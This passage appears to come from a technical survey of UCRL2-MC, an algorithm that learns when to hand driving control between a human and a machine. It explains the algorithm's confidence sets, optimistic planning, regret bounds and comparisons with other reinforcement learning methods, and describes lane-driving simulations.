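UCRL2-MC measures the possible error in an estimate using the *L1 distance* between two probability distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, if one driver slows down with probability 0.9 and keeps speed with probability 0.1, and another does so with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the distance between their distributions is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The largest possible distance is 2, between distributions that have no outcome in common.

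A confidence set contains every distribution within a certain distance, the *radius*, of the estimate. There is one set for each agent in each state and one for each action in each state. If $t_k = (k-1)L$ is the number of steps so far and $\delta$ is the chosen error rate, the radii are

$$\beta_D(s,d) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\left(t_k^7\,|S||D|\,2^{|A|+1}/\delta\right)}{\max\{1, N_k(s,d)\}}}, \qquad \beta(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\left(t_k^7\,|S||A|\,2^{|S|+1}/\delta\right)}{\max\{1, N'_k(s,a)\}}},$$

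where $|D|$ is the number of agents. (Before the first episode $t_k$ is zero, so the formulas don't apply and every distribution is plausible.)

The counts in the denominators matter most. Halving a radius takes four times as many observations. The numerators come from the proof that the sets are reliable. They contain powers of two because an estimate can be wrong about any group of outcomes, and $m$ outcomes form $2^m$ groups. The factor $t_k^7$ makes the chance of an error fall fast enough between episodes that the total over all episodes is less than $\delta$.

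Most tasks have far more states than actions, so the environment takes more data to estimate than an agent's policy does. Consider a task with 100 states, 5 actions, 2 agents, 20 steps per episode and an error rate of 5%. After 1,000 episodes, an agent must have had control in a state 41 times before its confidence set excludes any policy. An action must have been tried in a state 75 times before its confidence set excludes any distribution over next states. Reducing the radius of these sets to 0.2 takes about 4,100 observations of the agent and 7,400 of the action.

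These numbers are large for a task of this size. In 20,000 steps, the car visits each state 200 times on average. If the two drivers share those visits equally, each has 100 turns per state and a radius of 1.28. If they also take all five actions equally often, each action has 40 trials, and its confidence set still contains every possible distribution. Real driving is less even, so the radii shrink faster in the states the car visits most.

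Other versions of the same construction can be even more cautious. For episodes of fixed length, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses L1 sets with a radius of $4\sqrt{|S|\ln(|S||A|LK/\delta)/n}$ after $n$ trials. In the same task, with a total of 1,000 episodes, an action would need more than 7,600 trials before this set excluded anything. Such formulas use constants that make the proofs work and have not been tuned for fast learning.

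*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes UCRL2's "unacceptable empirical performance" to overly wide sets of this kind. One problem it identifies is that an L1 radius has to allow for every outcome that might be possible. A car can usually reach only a few states in one step, but the formula for $\beta(s,a)$ allows for all 100. If the designer knew that only five next states were possible, 42 trials would be enough to start excluding distributions, instead of 75. The paper's algorithm, UCRL3, bounds each transition probability separately and uses tighter statistical inequalities. The same criticism applies to UCRL2-MC, because it takes the form of its sets from UCRL2.

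### Planning with the most favourable plausible model

UCRL2-MC looks for the lowest expected cost that any switching policy could achieve in any plausible model. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be this optimistic cost from step $t$ onwards, when the state is $s$ and agent $d$ acted last, and let $w_t(s,d')$ be the optimistic cost of giving control to agent $d'$, leaving out any switch at step $t$. Theorem 1 of Balazadeh and colleagues, rearranged into these two parts, gives

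$$w_t(s,d') = c_c(d') + \min_{p_{d'}} \sum_a p_{d'}(a \mid s)\left[c_e(s,a) + \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d')\right],$$

$$v_t(s,d) = \min_{d'}\left[c_x(d',d) + w_t(s,d')\right],$$

with $v_{L+1}(s,d) = 0$. The minimum over $p_{d'}$ covers every policy in the agent's confidence set, and the minimum over $p$ covers every distribution in the set for that state and action. Without those two minimisations, this is the recursion for a planner who knows everything.

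The planner can solve the problem in small pieces because the confidence sets are independent. Assuming that a driver is careful in one state does not restrict what the planner can assume about the same driver in another state, or about the road. The planner can even assume that the driver behaves differently in the same state at steps 3 and 7.

The planner first finds the most favourable transitions for each action, which give that action its cost. It then finds the most favourable policy for each agent, and finally picks the agent. The steps must follow this order because the planner needs the cost of every action to find the most favourable policies.

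**The transitions.** In an invented example, a car that keeps its speed will next be on a clear road, in slow traffic or in a near miss. The costs from then on are 0, 10 and 20, whoever is driving. The estimated probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the radius is 0.4. The planner finds the most favourable distribution in two steps:

1. It adds half the radius, 0.2, to the cheapest outcome. The probability of a clear road rises from 0.5 to 0.7.
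2. It takes 0.2 away from the other outcomes, starting with the most expensive. The near miss had a probability of only 0.1, so it drops to 0, and slow traffic drops from 0.4 to 0.3 to make up the rest.

The planner moves probability equal to only half the radius because the L1 distance counts moved probability twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The expected later cost falls from $0.4 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 6$ to $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. Keeping speed has no immediate cost, so its optimistic cost is 3.

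In *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, Strehl and Littman (2008) proved that a reward-maximising version of this procedure gives the best result. Translated to costs, their argument is that moving any added probability from another outcome to the lowest-cost one would lower the total. The same reasoning explains why probability is taken from the highest-cost outcomes first.

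Slowing down has an immediate cost of 1 for lost time. It leads to a clear road with an estimated probability of 0.9 and to slow traffic with an estimated probability of 0.1, and the radius is 0.2. Moving the 0.1 from slow traffic to a clear road makes a clear road certain, so the optimistic cost of slowing down is 1.

The planner now applies the same procedure to each agent's policy, with the two actions as the outcomes. Slowing down has the lower cost, so the planner shifts probability towards it. The machine has driven here often, so its radius is only 0.1. Its estimated probability of slowing down is 50%, and the most favourable plausible figure is 55%, which gives a cost of $0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 3 = 1.9$. The human has driven here much less, so the radius is 0.8. The estimate is 40%, but 80% is still plausible, which gives a cost of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$.

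If control and switching cost nothing, the human gets control. The machine is the better driver on the plain estimates because it slows down more often, and the human is chosen only because 80% has not been ruled out. If the machine already has control and its own control cost is zero, it hands over only when the human's control cost plus the switching cost is less than 0.5. The hysteresis band works as before, but it now applies to the difference in optimistic costs, so uncertainty about an agent can be enough to push that difference outside the band.

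Suppose the human drives here many more times and still slows down 40% of the time. Once the radius has shrunk to 0.2, the most favourable plausible figure is 50%, which gives a cost of 2. The machine's cost of 1.9 is now lower, so control switches to the machine.

None of this takes much computing. In the task with 100 states, the planner solves 1,000 inner problems at each step, one for every combination of state, action and agent. Each problem involves at most 100 next states, so a 20-step episode takes about two million small operations, plus some sorting.

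### What optimism does on the road

In the first episode, the planner assumes that any agent would take the best possible action and that the best possible result would follow. The human and the machine then differ only in their control and switching costs. If human control costs more and the machine starts in control, the machine stays in control. The planner has not yet seen the human make a mistake, so it switches to the human once the machine's record is bad enough to outweigh the human's extra costs.

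Strehl and Littman explain the logic with slot machines. A player keeps a confidence interval for each machine's average payout and always plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper bound. If that interval is narrow, the machine must be close to the best. If it is wide, the machine may turn out to be poor, but playing it narrows the interval. Giving control to an unfamiliar agent likewise leads to either good driving or useful data.

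If a learner relied on plain estimates, a few bad early turns by the human could lead it to always choose the machine, and its estimate of the human would never improve. With UCRL2-MC, the human's confidence set stays wide until there are enough data to narrow it. The set also widens slowly while the human is not driving, because $t_k$ keeps growing while $N_k(s,d)$ stays fixed.

UCRL2-MC also has to explore the road indirectly. To gather data on an action, it must give control to an agent who might take that action, whereas an optimistic learner in an ordinary MDP can take the action itself. Suppose the radius for keeping speed in the example were 1 instead of 0.4. The planner could then move 0.5 of the probability to the clear road, making a clear road certain. The optimistic cost of keeping speed would be 0, less than the cost of slowing down, so the planner would choose the agent who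 might plausibly keep speed more often. When there is little data on a risky action, UCRL2-MC therefore favours the driver who may be more inclined to take it.

If neither agent ever takes some action, the records will contain no evidence of its effect. The planner can still assume that the action would have a perfect result, and rate an agent more highly for possibly taking it. Only repeated observations of that agent taking other actions lower this rating.

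Optimism leads the algorithm to explore a busy junction as readily as an empty car park, except where the costs differ, so some of the data will come from collisions if collisions are possible. The policy also cannot change during an episode. At each step, the system gives control to the agent specified by $\pi_t(s_t, d_{t-1})$ and records the agent's action and the next state, but it uses the new counts only when it plans for the next episode. If an episode is an hour's commute and the driver does something alarming in the first minute, the switching policy will stay the same for the other 59. UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, has no such fixed schedule and plans again as soon as the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. Strehl and Littman's algorithm updates its plan after every step that adds to its data.

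### What separate confidence sets gain

The counts $N'_k(s,a)$ combine the human's and the machine's actions. If the human has slowed down 300 times in some state and the machine 100 times, the estimate of what happens after slowing down uses all 400 trials. In the 100-state task, its radius after 1,000 episodes would be 0.86. With separate estimates for each driver, the machine's would use only 100 trials and have a radius of 1.72. Sharing the counts helps even in a state where the machine has never driven, since only its choice of action is unknown there.

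The combined estimate relies on an action having the same effect whoever takes it. If both drivers' actions are recorded as "brake", but the human brakes much harder than the machine, the estimate will be wrong for both. More data won't help, because the confidence set will shrink around a mixture of the two effects. The designer can divide braking into gentle and hard, but then there are more actions to learn about.

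*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) applies the same idea more generally. When the designer knows which parts of a task influence which others, a learner can build its confidence sets around that structure and get tighter bounds. In UCRL2-MC, the known structure is that the agent affects the next state only through the action.

Because the confidence sets are separate, a manufacturer that knows exactly how its software behaves can replace the machine's set with the true probabilities and keep the others.

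If the owner sells the car, the algorithm can reset the counts for the human and keep those for the road. UCRL2 mixes the two, so little of what it had learned would carry over.

For a fleet, Balazadeh and colleagues run one copy of UCRL2-MC for each team. Each copy has its own confidence sets for its agents, but all copies share the confidence sets for the environment. This sharing improves the regret bound relative to UCRL2. The mathematics requires the teams' environments to have identical transition probabilities, although Balazadeh and colleagues describe them as "similar". Cars in Oslo and Athens could share data only if the state included whatever makes driving in the two cities different, such as ice.

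### Assumptions

UCRL2-MC relies on the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions. Speed and position are continuous, so a designer has to divide them into ranges. The algorithm keeps separate counts for each range, and what it learns at 50 km/h tells it nothing about 70 km/h if the two are different states.
- The system observes the full state and every action. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, the record shows a driver who brakes for no reason.
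- The designer supplies all the costs. UCRL2 is more general here, because it also estimates average rewards and keeps a confidence interval for each.
- Every episode has the same number of steps, and then the task restarts. An early mistake therefore can't trap the learner in a bad part of the task for good. Jaksch and colleagues manage without restarts, but they have to assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, and their regret bound grows with the number of steps this takes.
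- Whoever the switching policy names takes control, and nobody else does.
- Each agent's action probabilities depend only on the current state and stay the same from one episode to the next.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept when the agent is human. UCRL2-MC combines observations from all steps and all episodes, so if a driver improves over a year, the estimate will be an average of the driver's earlier and later behavior. The confidence set will shrink around that average as if the driver had never changed.

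Balazadeh and colleagues note that adding information to the state can sometimes account for behaviour that depends on the past. It is easy to underestimate how much more data this requires. Adding a variable with five possible values turns 100 states into 500. An action then needs 214 trials in a state, instead of 75, before its confidence set excludes anything, and there are five times as many combinations of state and action to try. For a driver who behaves differently just after taking over, Balazadeh and colleagues suggest keeping separate confidence sets that depend on who had control one step earlier.

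## Regret bounds for learned switching

Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the regret of UCRL2-MC grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their bound counts steps instead of episodes, so $T = KL$ is the total number of steps in $K$ episodes. The designer must scale the costs so that $c_e + c_c + c_x$ is always below 1. Theorem 2, with the constants from its proof, then guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

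$$R(T) \;\le\; 13L\sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T\ln\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}} \;+\; 12L|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\ln\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}}.$$

The first term accounts for the regret from learning how the agents behave, and the second for the regret from learning how the environment responds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they are $L\sqrt{|A||S||D|T}$ and $L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$.

The lane-driving simulation in the same paper has 1,875 states, 3 actions, 2 agents and 10 steps per episode. At this size, the agents' term is about $1{,}060\sqrt{T}$ and the environment's term is about $32{,}500\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm was originally motivated by uncertainty about the human driver, but 97% of the bound comes from learning about the road. If the manufacturer already had an exact model of the road, the environment's term would disappear and the bound would be about 1/32 as large.

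The switching cost affects the bound only through the scaling of the costs. In the simulation, a collision costs 10, a step of human control 0.2 and a handover 0.1, so the designer has to divide all costs by slightly more than 10.3. The bound in the original units is larger by the same factor. Raising the handover cost from 0.1 to 10 would nearly double the bound in those units.

### How the proof works

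The true probabilities fall outside the confidence sets for episode $k$ with probability at most $\delta/t_k^6$, where $t_k$ is the number of steps before the episode. Balazadeh and colleagues count the maximum loss of $L$ for each of the first $\sqrt{K/L}$ episodes, which adds at most $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. With 20,000 episodes of 10 steps, this adds 440 for the first 44 episodes. With high probability, the sets contain the true probabilities in all later episodes.

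Optimism then limits the regret because, with the true model among the plausible ones, the planner's forecast cannot exceed the true cost of the best policy. If the forecast is 3 and the planned policy has a true average cost of 5, the regret for that episode is at most 2, since the best policy's cost is at least 3. In general, regret is no larger than the error in the forecast. More data reduce that error, even though the learner never learns the best policy's cost.

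The forecast is wrong because the optimistic model differs from the true one. Both lie within a radius $\beta$ of the same estimate, so the L1 distance between them is at most $2\beta$, and getting from one to the other means moving a probability of at most $\beta$. The rest of the episode costs between 0 and $L$, so this changes the expected cost by at most $L\beta$. Adding up the errors for the agent's choice and the environment's response at every step gives a limit on the regret $\Delta_k$ of episode $k$:

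$$\Delta_k \le L\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \min\{1,\beta_D(s_t,d_t)\} + \min\{1,\beta(s_t,a_t)\}\right].$$

The last step is to add up the radii over all episodes. After $n$ observations, a radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the sum $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is less than $2\sqrt{n}$. For 100 observations, the sum is about 18.6. If $W$ distributions share $T$ observations, the total is largest when each gets the same number, so it is always less than $2\sqrt{WT}$, which is the source of the $\sqrt{T}$ in the regret bound.

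The radius also grows with the number of outcomes, $m$, because its numerator contains the logarithm of $2^m$. Each part of the bound therefore has the form $L\sqrt{mWT}$. The same formula gives the bound for UCRL2, which learns where the car ends up after each choice of agent and ignores the action in between.

| What the algorithm learns | Distributions, $W$ | Outcomes, $m$ | Term in the bound |
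|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2-MC: agents' actions | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert D\rvert$ | $\lvert A\rvert$ | $L\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert\lvert D\rvert T}$ |
| UCRL2-MC: next states after actions | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ | $\lvert S\rvert$ | $L\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert T}$ |
| UCRL2: next states after choices of agent | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert D\rvert$ | $\lvert S\rvert$ | $L\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert D\rvert T}$ |

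UCRL2-MC updates its counts only between episodes, which adds terms proportional to $L^2$. Balazadeh and colleagues absorb these terms into the main ones. The added terms matter only when $T$ is small, and regret can't exceed $T$ in any case.

### One team: UCRL2 has the better bound

For a single team, the bound for UCRL2-MC divided by the bound for UCRL2 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|S|}} + \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|D|}},$$

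leaving out constants and logarithms. In the lane-driving task this is $0.04 + 1.22 = 1.26$, so the specialised algorithm has the worse guarantee. There are three actions but only two agents, and separating the drivers from the road means learning the effects of all three actions. With 2 actions and 10 agents, the ratio would be 0.48.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, concluded that UCRL2-MC has higher regret than UCRL2. The journal version says only that it may. The weaker claim is correct, because comparing two upper bounds doesn't establish which algorithm has lower regret. In the single-team simulations, the two algorithms had similar regret.

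The comparison also gives UCRL2 an advantage. Its bound assumes that the algorithm pools data across previous drivers, using prior knowledge that the previous driver has no effect on where the car goes next. A standard version would treat the 3,750 pairs of state and last agent as separate states. This would multiply its bound by $|D|$ and lower the ratio to 0.63, in favour of UCRL2-MC.

Balazadeh and colleagues think a more careful analysis could replace the full number of actions in the regret bound with the number that the agents use. If both agents only ever take 3 of 16 possible actions, the effects of the other 13 are irrelevant to choosing between the agents.

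### Many teams: the order reverses

Corollary 3 covers $N$ teams, each with its own drivers and each driving for $T$ steps in the same environment. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their combined regret is at most

$$\rho_1 NL\sqrt{|A||S||D|\,T\log\frac{|S||D|T}{\delta}} \;+\; \rho_2 L|S|\sqrt{|A|\,NT\log\frac{|S||A|T}{\delta}},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are constants. The agents' term is $N$ times as large as before, because observing one driver reveals nothing about another. The environment's term grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, because all the cars contribute to the same estimates of the road. Separate copies of UCRL2 can't share data in this way, so their combined bound grows in proportion to $N$. The ratio of the two bounds becomes

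$$\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|S|}} + \sqrt{\frac{|A|}{|D|N}}.$$

The table gives this ratio for the lane-driving task and for the same task with 16 actions. Values below 1 favour UCRL2-MC.

| Teams | 3 actions | 16 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

When there are far more states than actions, UCRL2-MC has the better bound once the number of cars $N$ exceeds roughly $|A|/|D|$. Two cars are enough with 3 actions, and ten are enough with 16. The ratio of the bounds cannot fall below $\sqrt{|A|/|S|}$, which is 0.04 in the lane-driving task, because UCRL2-MC must still learn about each car's drivers separately.

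### How loose the bound is

A regret bound is informative only when it is lower than the trivial limit, which is $T$ here. In the lane-driving task, the bound is about $33{,}500\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and it drops below $T$ after 1.1 billion steps. At one step per second, that is 36 years of non-stop driving. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.01 per step would take 10,000 times as long.

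Restoring the constants and logarithms, with an error rate of 5%, moves the crossover to about 6.7 trillion steps. At the end of the 200,000-step simulation, even the simplified bound is 75 times the trivial one, although the measured regret is already growing sublinearly.

If a thousand cars in the same environment share data, the simplified bound becomes informative after 4.4 million steps per car, or about 50 days. For a single car with a perfect model of the road, the bound becomes informative after 1.1 million steps, or 13 days.

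The bound is loose partly because it counts a loss of up to $L$ for each unit of misplaced probability, even when the outcomes are almost equally good or the episode is nearly over. It also allows for 1,875 possible next states, but in the simulation at most 192 can follow a given action, because the car sees three new cells, each of four possible types, and there are three traffic levels. Using the smaller number would cut the environment's term by a factor of about three.

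### Sharper bounds for ordinary MDPs

Better general algorithms than UCRL2 now exist, and any of them can learn to switch by working on the augmented MDP. In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) introduced UCBVI, whose regret is of order

$$\sqrt{HSAT} + H^2S^2A + H\sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithms, where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. The corresponding bound for UCRL2 is $HS\sqrt{AT}$.

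UCBVI's regret bound is smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ because UCBVI requires only an accurate average of future costs, whereas UCRL2 requires an accurate distribution over all next states. Confusing two next states that have the same future cost does not change this average. UCBVI removes a further factor of $\sqrt{H}$ by measuring how much future costs vary, instead of assuming that they can always range from 0 to $H$.

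For large $T$, the first idea might also work in UCRL2-MC. Removing a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$ from the environment's term would make it 43 times smaller in the lane-driving task, and smaller than the agents' term. I know of no obstacle in the model, but a proof would have to handle the agents' unknown policies at the same time.

Later work has focused on the terms that dominate early in learning. The algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* removes UCBVI's large second term, but for MDPs whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. For the same kind of MDP, *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bound on expected regret that has no logarithms in its leading term, $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, so it matches the lower bound up to a constant when $K$ is large.

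In the switching model, the probabilities are the same at every step, which should make learning easier. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, its regret bound is $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$ up to logarithms, however long the episode is.

The next table applies these results to the lane-driving task, with 3,750 pairs as states and 2 agents as actions. It leaves out constants and logarithms and scales all bounds to a maximum cost of 1 per step.

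| Bound | Leading term | Separate lower-order term | Steps until the bound is below $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balazadeh and colleagues | $33{,}500\sqrt{T}$ | none | 1.1 billion |
| Azar and colleagues | $274\sqrt{T}$ | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* | $866\sqrt{T}$ | none | 750,000 |
| Zamir and colleagues | $866\sqrt{T}$ | 28 billion | 28 billion |
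| Zhou and colleagues | $274\sqrt{T}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ | $3 \times 10^{30}$ |

A bound with a much better leading term can thus take longer to become informative. The figure of 750,000 steps is too low because it omits the fifth power of a logarithm under the bound's square root. With an error rate of 5% and a constant of 1, including the logarithm moves the crossover above 100 trillion steps, later than for UCRL2-MC.

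Bounds that depend on the task can be lower. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* also proves a bound of order $\sqrt{SAH^2Kc^*} + SAH^2$, where $c^*$ is the expected cost of an episode under the best policy. If that cost is 1% of the maximum, the leading term is a tenth of its worst-case value. The expected cost may well be low in driving, since a good human-machine team rarely hits anything.

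Posterior sampling is an alternative to optimism in which the learner, before each episode, draws one model at random from its posterior and plans for that model. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the leading term of its regret is also optimal up to logarithmic factors. This bound is on regret averaged over the learner's prior, so it doesn't cover a driver to whom the prior gave very low probability.

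Knowing the task's structure could help far more than any of these refinements. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* proves regret bounds that depend on the number of parameters needed to describe a structured task, which can be far smaller than the number of states. A table of transition probabilities for the lane-driving task has about 10.5 million free entries, but a designer who already knew how the simulated road worked would have to learn only 15 numbers about it: six for how traffic changes and nine for how often each type of cell appears at each traffic level.

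### Lower bounds

Balazadeh and colleagues prove no lower bound for switching, but one follows from ordinary MDPs. Suppose that control and switching cost nothing, and that each agent always takes one action of its own. One always brakes, for example, and the other always keeps its speed. Choosing an agent is then the same as choosing an action, so learning to switch is at least as hard as learning an ordinary MDP with $|D|$ actions. (This needs at least as many actions as agents.) The lower bound that Azar and colleagues cite for such MDPs becomes, up to a constant,

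$$\sqrt{L|S||D|T}.$$

In the lane-driving task, this lower bound is about $194\sqrt{T}$, and the simplified bound for UCRL2-MC is 173 times as large. The leading term for UCBVI is $\sqrt{L|S||D|^2T}$, which exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of $\sqrt{|D|}$. The best achievable worst-case regret is therefore known almost exactly for one team over a very long run, and UCRL2-MC is not guaranteed to reach it. It remains uncertain for the early episodes and for fleets. For fleets, this argument doesn't show whether the growth in Corollary 3 is the best possible.

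A lower bound for a particular task, rather than the worst case, would show how often a learner must try the wrong driver on that task. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) answers a similar question for language models that can pass queries to experts with limited capacity. Even at confidence levels where the model should always answer for itself, any efficient learner must consult the experts a number of times proportional to $\log T$ to rule out that deferring would be better. The same reasoning suggests that a car must occasionally hand over to the worse driver, but the proof covers the queueing problem, not sequential driving decisions.

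### An easier benchmark

Learning is much easier if the aim is only to match the better of the two drivers. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013) give a learner a set of policies and ask it to do as well as the best one. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of average reward, runs it for a stretch, and updates the estimate. Its regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the learner estimates one average per policy instead of thousands of distributions.

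When the two policies are the human and the machine, the benchmark is the better of the two driving alone. In the earlier example with clear and busy traffic, the human alone has a cost of 1 per step. A policy that uses the machine in clear traffic and the human in busy traffic has a long-run cost of 0.7 per step, including handovers. A learner that quickly settled on the human would have almost no regret against the better driver, but its cost would remain 0.3 per step higher than that of the best switching policy.

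### Three meanings of "switching cost"

Besides the cost of a handover, researchers use the term "switching cost" for two other quantities, which have their own theorems.

Bai, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, count changes to the learner's *policy* between episodes, adding one for each combination of state and step at which the new policy assigns a different action. Such changes can be burdensome in medicine, where experts may have to approve every new treatment policy. The paper's algorithm updates its policy less and less often as data accumulate. Its regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, while the number of changes grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. They also prove that any algorithm with sublinear regret needs on the order of $HSA$ changes.

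A fixed switching policy has zero cost in this sense, even if it hands over control 40 times on every drive, because the policy never changes. A learner that assigns all of Monday's drive to the human and all of Tuesday's to the machine has at most one handover per drive, but it changes every entry in its policy overnight. UCRL2-MC may change its policy after every episode, and Theorem 2 includes no cost for these changes, though they might matter to a driver who has got used to taking over just before the roadworks.

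The term has another meaning in adversarial online learning, where an opponent can set new losses for every option in each round. The learner sees only the loss of the option it picks, and incurs a penalty whenever it switches options. Regret compares the learner's total loss, including penalties, with that of the best single option, which never incurs a penalty. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithms. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

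A simple strategy shows where the exponent comes from. If the learner keeps each choice for a block of $B$ rounds, it switches at most $T/B$ times, but its ordinary regret rises to about $\sqrt{TB}$ because it makes fewer decisions and each affects more rounds. Longer blocks therefore reduce the total switching penalty but make the learner slower to adapt. The switching penalty and ordinary regret balance at $B = T^{1/3}$, where both equal $T^{2/3}$.

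Handover costs don't force this slower rate on UCRL2-MC, because the model assumes that the drivers' habits and the road stay the same. Old observations remain valid, so the learner doesn't have to keep handing over control to check whether an opponent has changed the costs. In simpler problems with fixed average rewards, as Bai and colleagues explain, the UCB2 algorithm needs only on the order of $\log T$ switches between options to achieve the usual regret.

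The handover cost is also part of the MDP, so the planner's cost forecast includes every handover. If an exploratory policy hands over too often, the extra cost is part of the forecast error that the proof bounds. The best switching policy also incurs handover costs, and regret includes only the difference between the two policies' costs. Each episode starts with a given agent in control, so adopting a new policy between episodes adds no handover by itself.

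## Simulation tests in lane driving and RiverSwim

The evidence that UCRL2-MC learns at a practical speed comes from simulations, because the regret bounds become informative only after more driving than any car will do. Balazadeh and colleagues ran the algorithm on a small driving task and on RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration in reinforcement learning.

### The lane-driving task

The simulated road has three lanes, each a line of cells. At every step the car moves forward one cell while the driver steers left, steers right or goes straight. Steering left in the leftmost lane or right in the rightmost has no effect. An episode lasts ten steps. The environment cost depends on the car's cell: 0 for clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The other cars never move. A bad steering decision adds to the cost one step later, so the tenth decision has no effect on the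 total.

The simulator draws each cell independently, with probabilities that depend on the traffic level. The last column gives the average cost per cell.

| Traffic | Road | Grass | Stone | Car | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cars | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Light | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The traffic level stays the same from one row of cells to the next with probability 0.98 in light traffic and 0.99 otherwise, so more than 90% of episodes that start in heavy traffic stay in heavy traffic throughout. The state consists of the traffic level, the type of the current cell and the types of the cells the car could enter next.

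The machine learned to drive with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in episodes that started with no cars on the road. The road stayed free of cars in about nine out of ten episodes, so the machine had little chance to learn how to avoid them. Its driving is close to optimal on roads without cars.

At each step, the simulated human adds random noise to the true cost of each cell the car could enter, then steers towards the cell with the lowest noisy estimate. In the main test, the noise parameter, $\sigma_H$, is 2. If this is the standard deviation of the noise, a human choosing between clear road and one other type of cell picks grass 24% of the time, a stone 8% of the time, and another car about once in 5,000 choices.

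The simulated human is sloppy on an open road but almost never hits a car when there is a clear way round it, and the machine has the opposite weakness, so the pair is well suited to a switching algorithm. Collins, Weller and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that coordinating several agents helps only if they differ in performance or cost, and the designers built a large performance difference into this task. The test can establish whether the algorithm finds that difference, but not how well real drivers and software complement each other. Balazadeh and colleagues leave trials with real people to future work.

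### One team over 20,000 episodes

Each episode of the single-team test starts at a random traffic level. In the first version, each step of human control costs 0.2 and each handover costs 0.1, while in the second, both are free. Machine control is free in both versions.

Balazadeh and colleagues show sample drives from around episodes 5, 500 and 3,000. In the later drives, the algorithm uses the machine when traffic is light and switches to the human as traffic gets heavier. When human control and handovers carry no penalty, it gives the human control more often in heavy traffic.

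They also measured how much of the driving the human does, averaging over 500 simulated roads for each initial traffic level. The human's share rises with traffic in both versions. The plotted values are mostly about 20% to 40%, so the machine still does a lot of the driving in heavy traffic. This makes sense if the human is needed mainly when there is a car to avoid. When the driven car is in the middle lane, a rule that gave the human control only if another car occupied one of the three cells ahead would give the human 49% of steps in heavy traffic and 27% in light traffic.

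The first version is a weak test of switching costs. One collision costs as much as 100 handovers or 50 steps of human control, and the hysteresis band is only 0.2 wide, a tenth of the cost of driving over one patch of grass. With handover costs this low, switching is worthwhile for almost any real improvement in driving. Costs high enough to make the algorithm keep the worse driver for a few steps would have tested the planning more thoroughly.

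UCRL2-MC and a variant of UCRL2 that also plans once per episode perform about equally well in both versions, and the regret of each grows sublinearly. The regret of the human alone and of the machine alone grows linearly. The vertical axis of the plot for the first version runs to about 75,000, which suggests that the worst performer loses roughly 4 per episode compared with the best switching policy, equal to the penalty for driving over one stone.

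### Why the solo drivers' regret is linear

The solo drivers' regret is linear because neither driver changes during the simulation, so each loses the same expected amount in every episode. Any fixed policy that is worse than the benchmark has linear regret for the same reason, however it was designed. Balazadeh and colleagues attribute the drivers' linear regret to "a lack of exploration", which is misleading because exploration has nothing to do with it.

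A fixed policy that happened to be the best switching policy would have zero regret without exploring. A learner that handed control to a random driver in 5% of episodes forever would keep exploring, but its regret would still grow linearly because those episodes would keep adding to it.

The straight lines therefore reflect the drivers rather than learning. They confirm that the best division of the driving beats each driver alone by a steady margin, as expected from the task's design. UCRL2-MC does well to get close to that division without being given it, but a much simpler rule might get close too. Since traffic rarely changes during an episode, a designer could let the machine drive when there are no cars and the human drive otherwise. Balazadeh and colleagues did not include a hand-written rule like this as a baseline, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement requires learning.

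### Ten teams over 5,000 episodes

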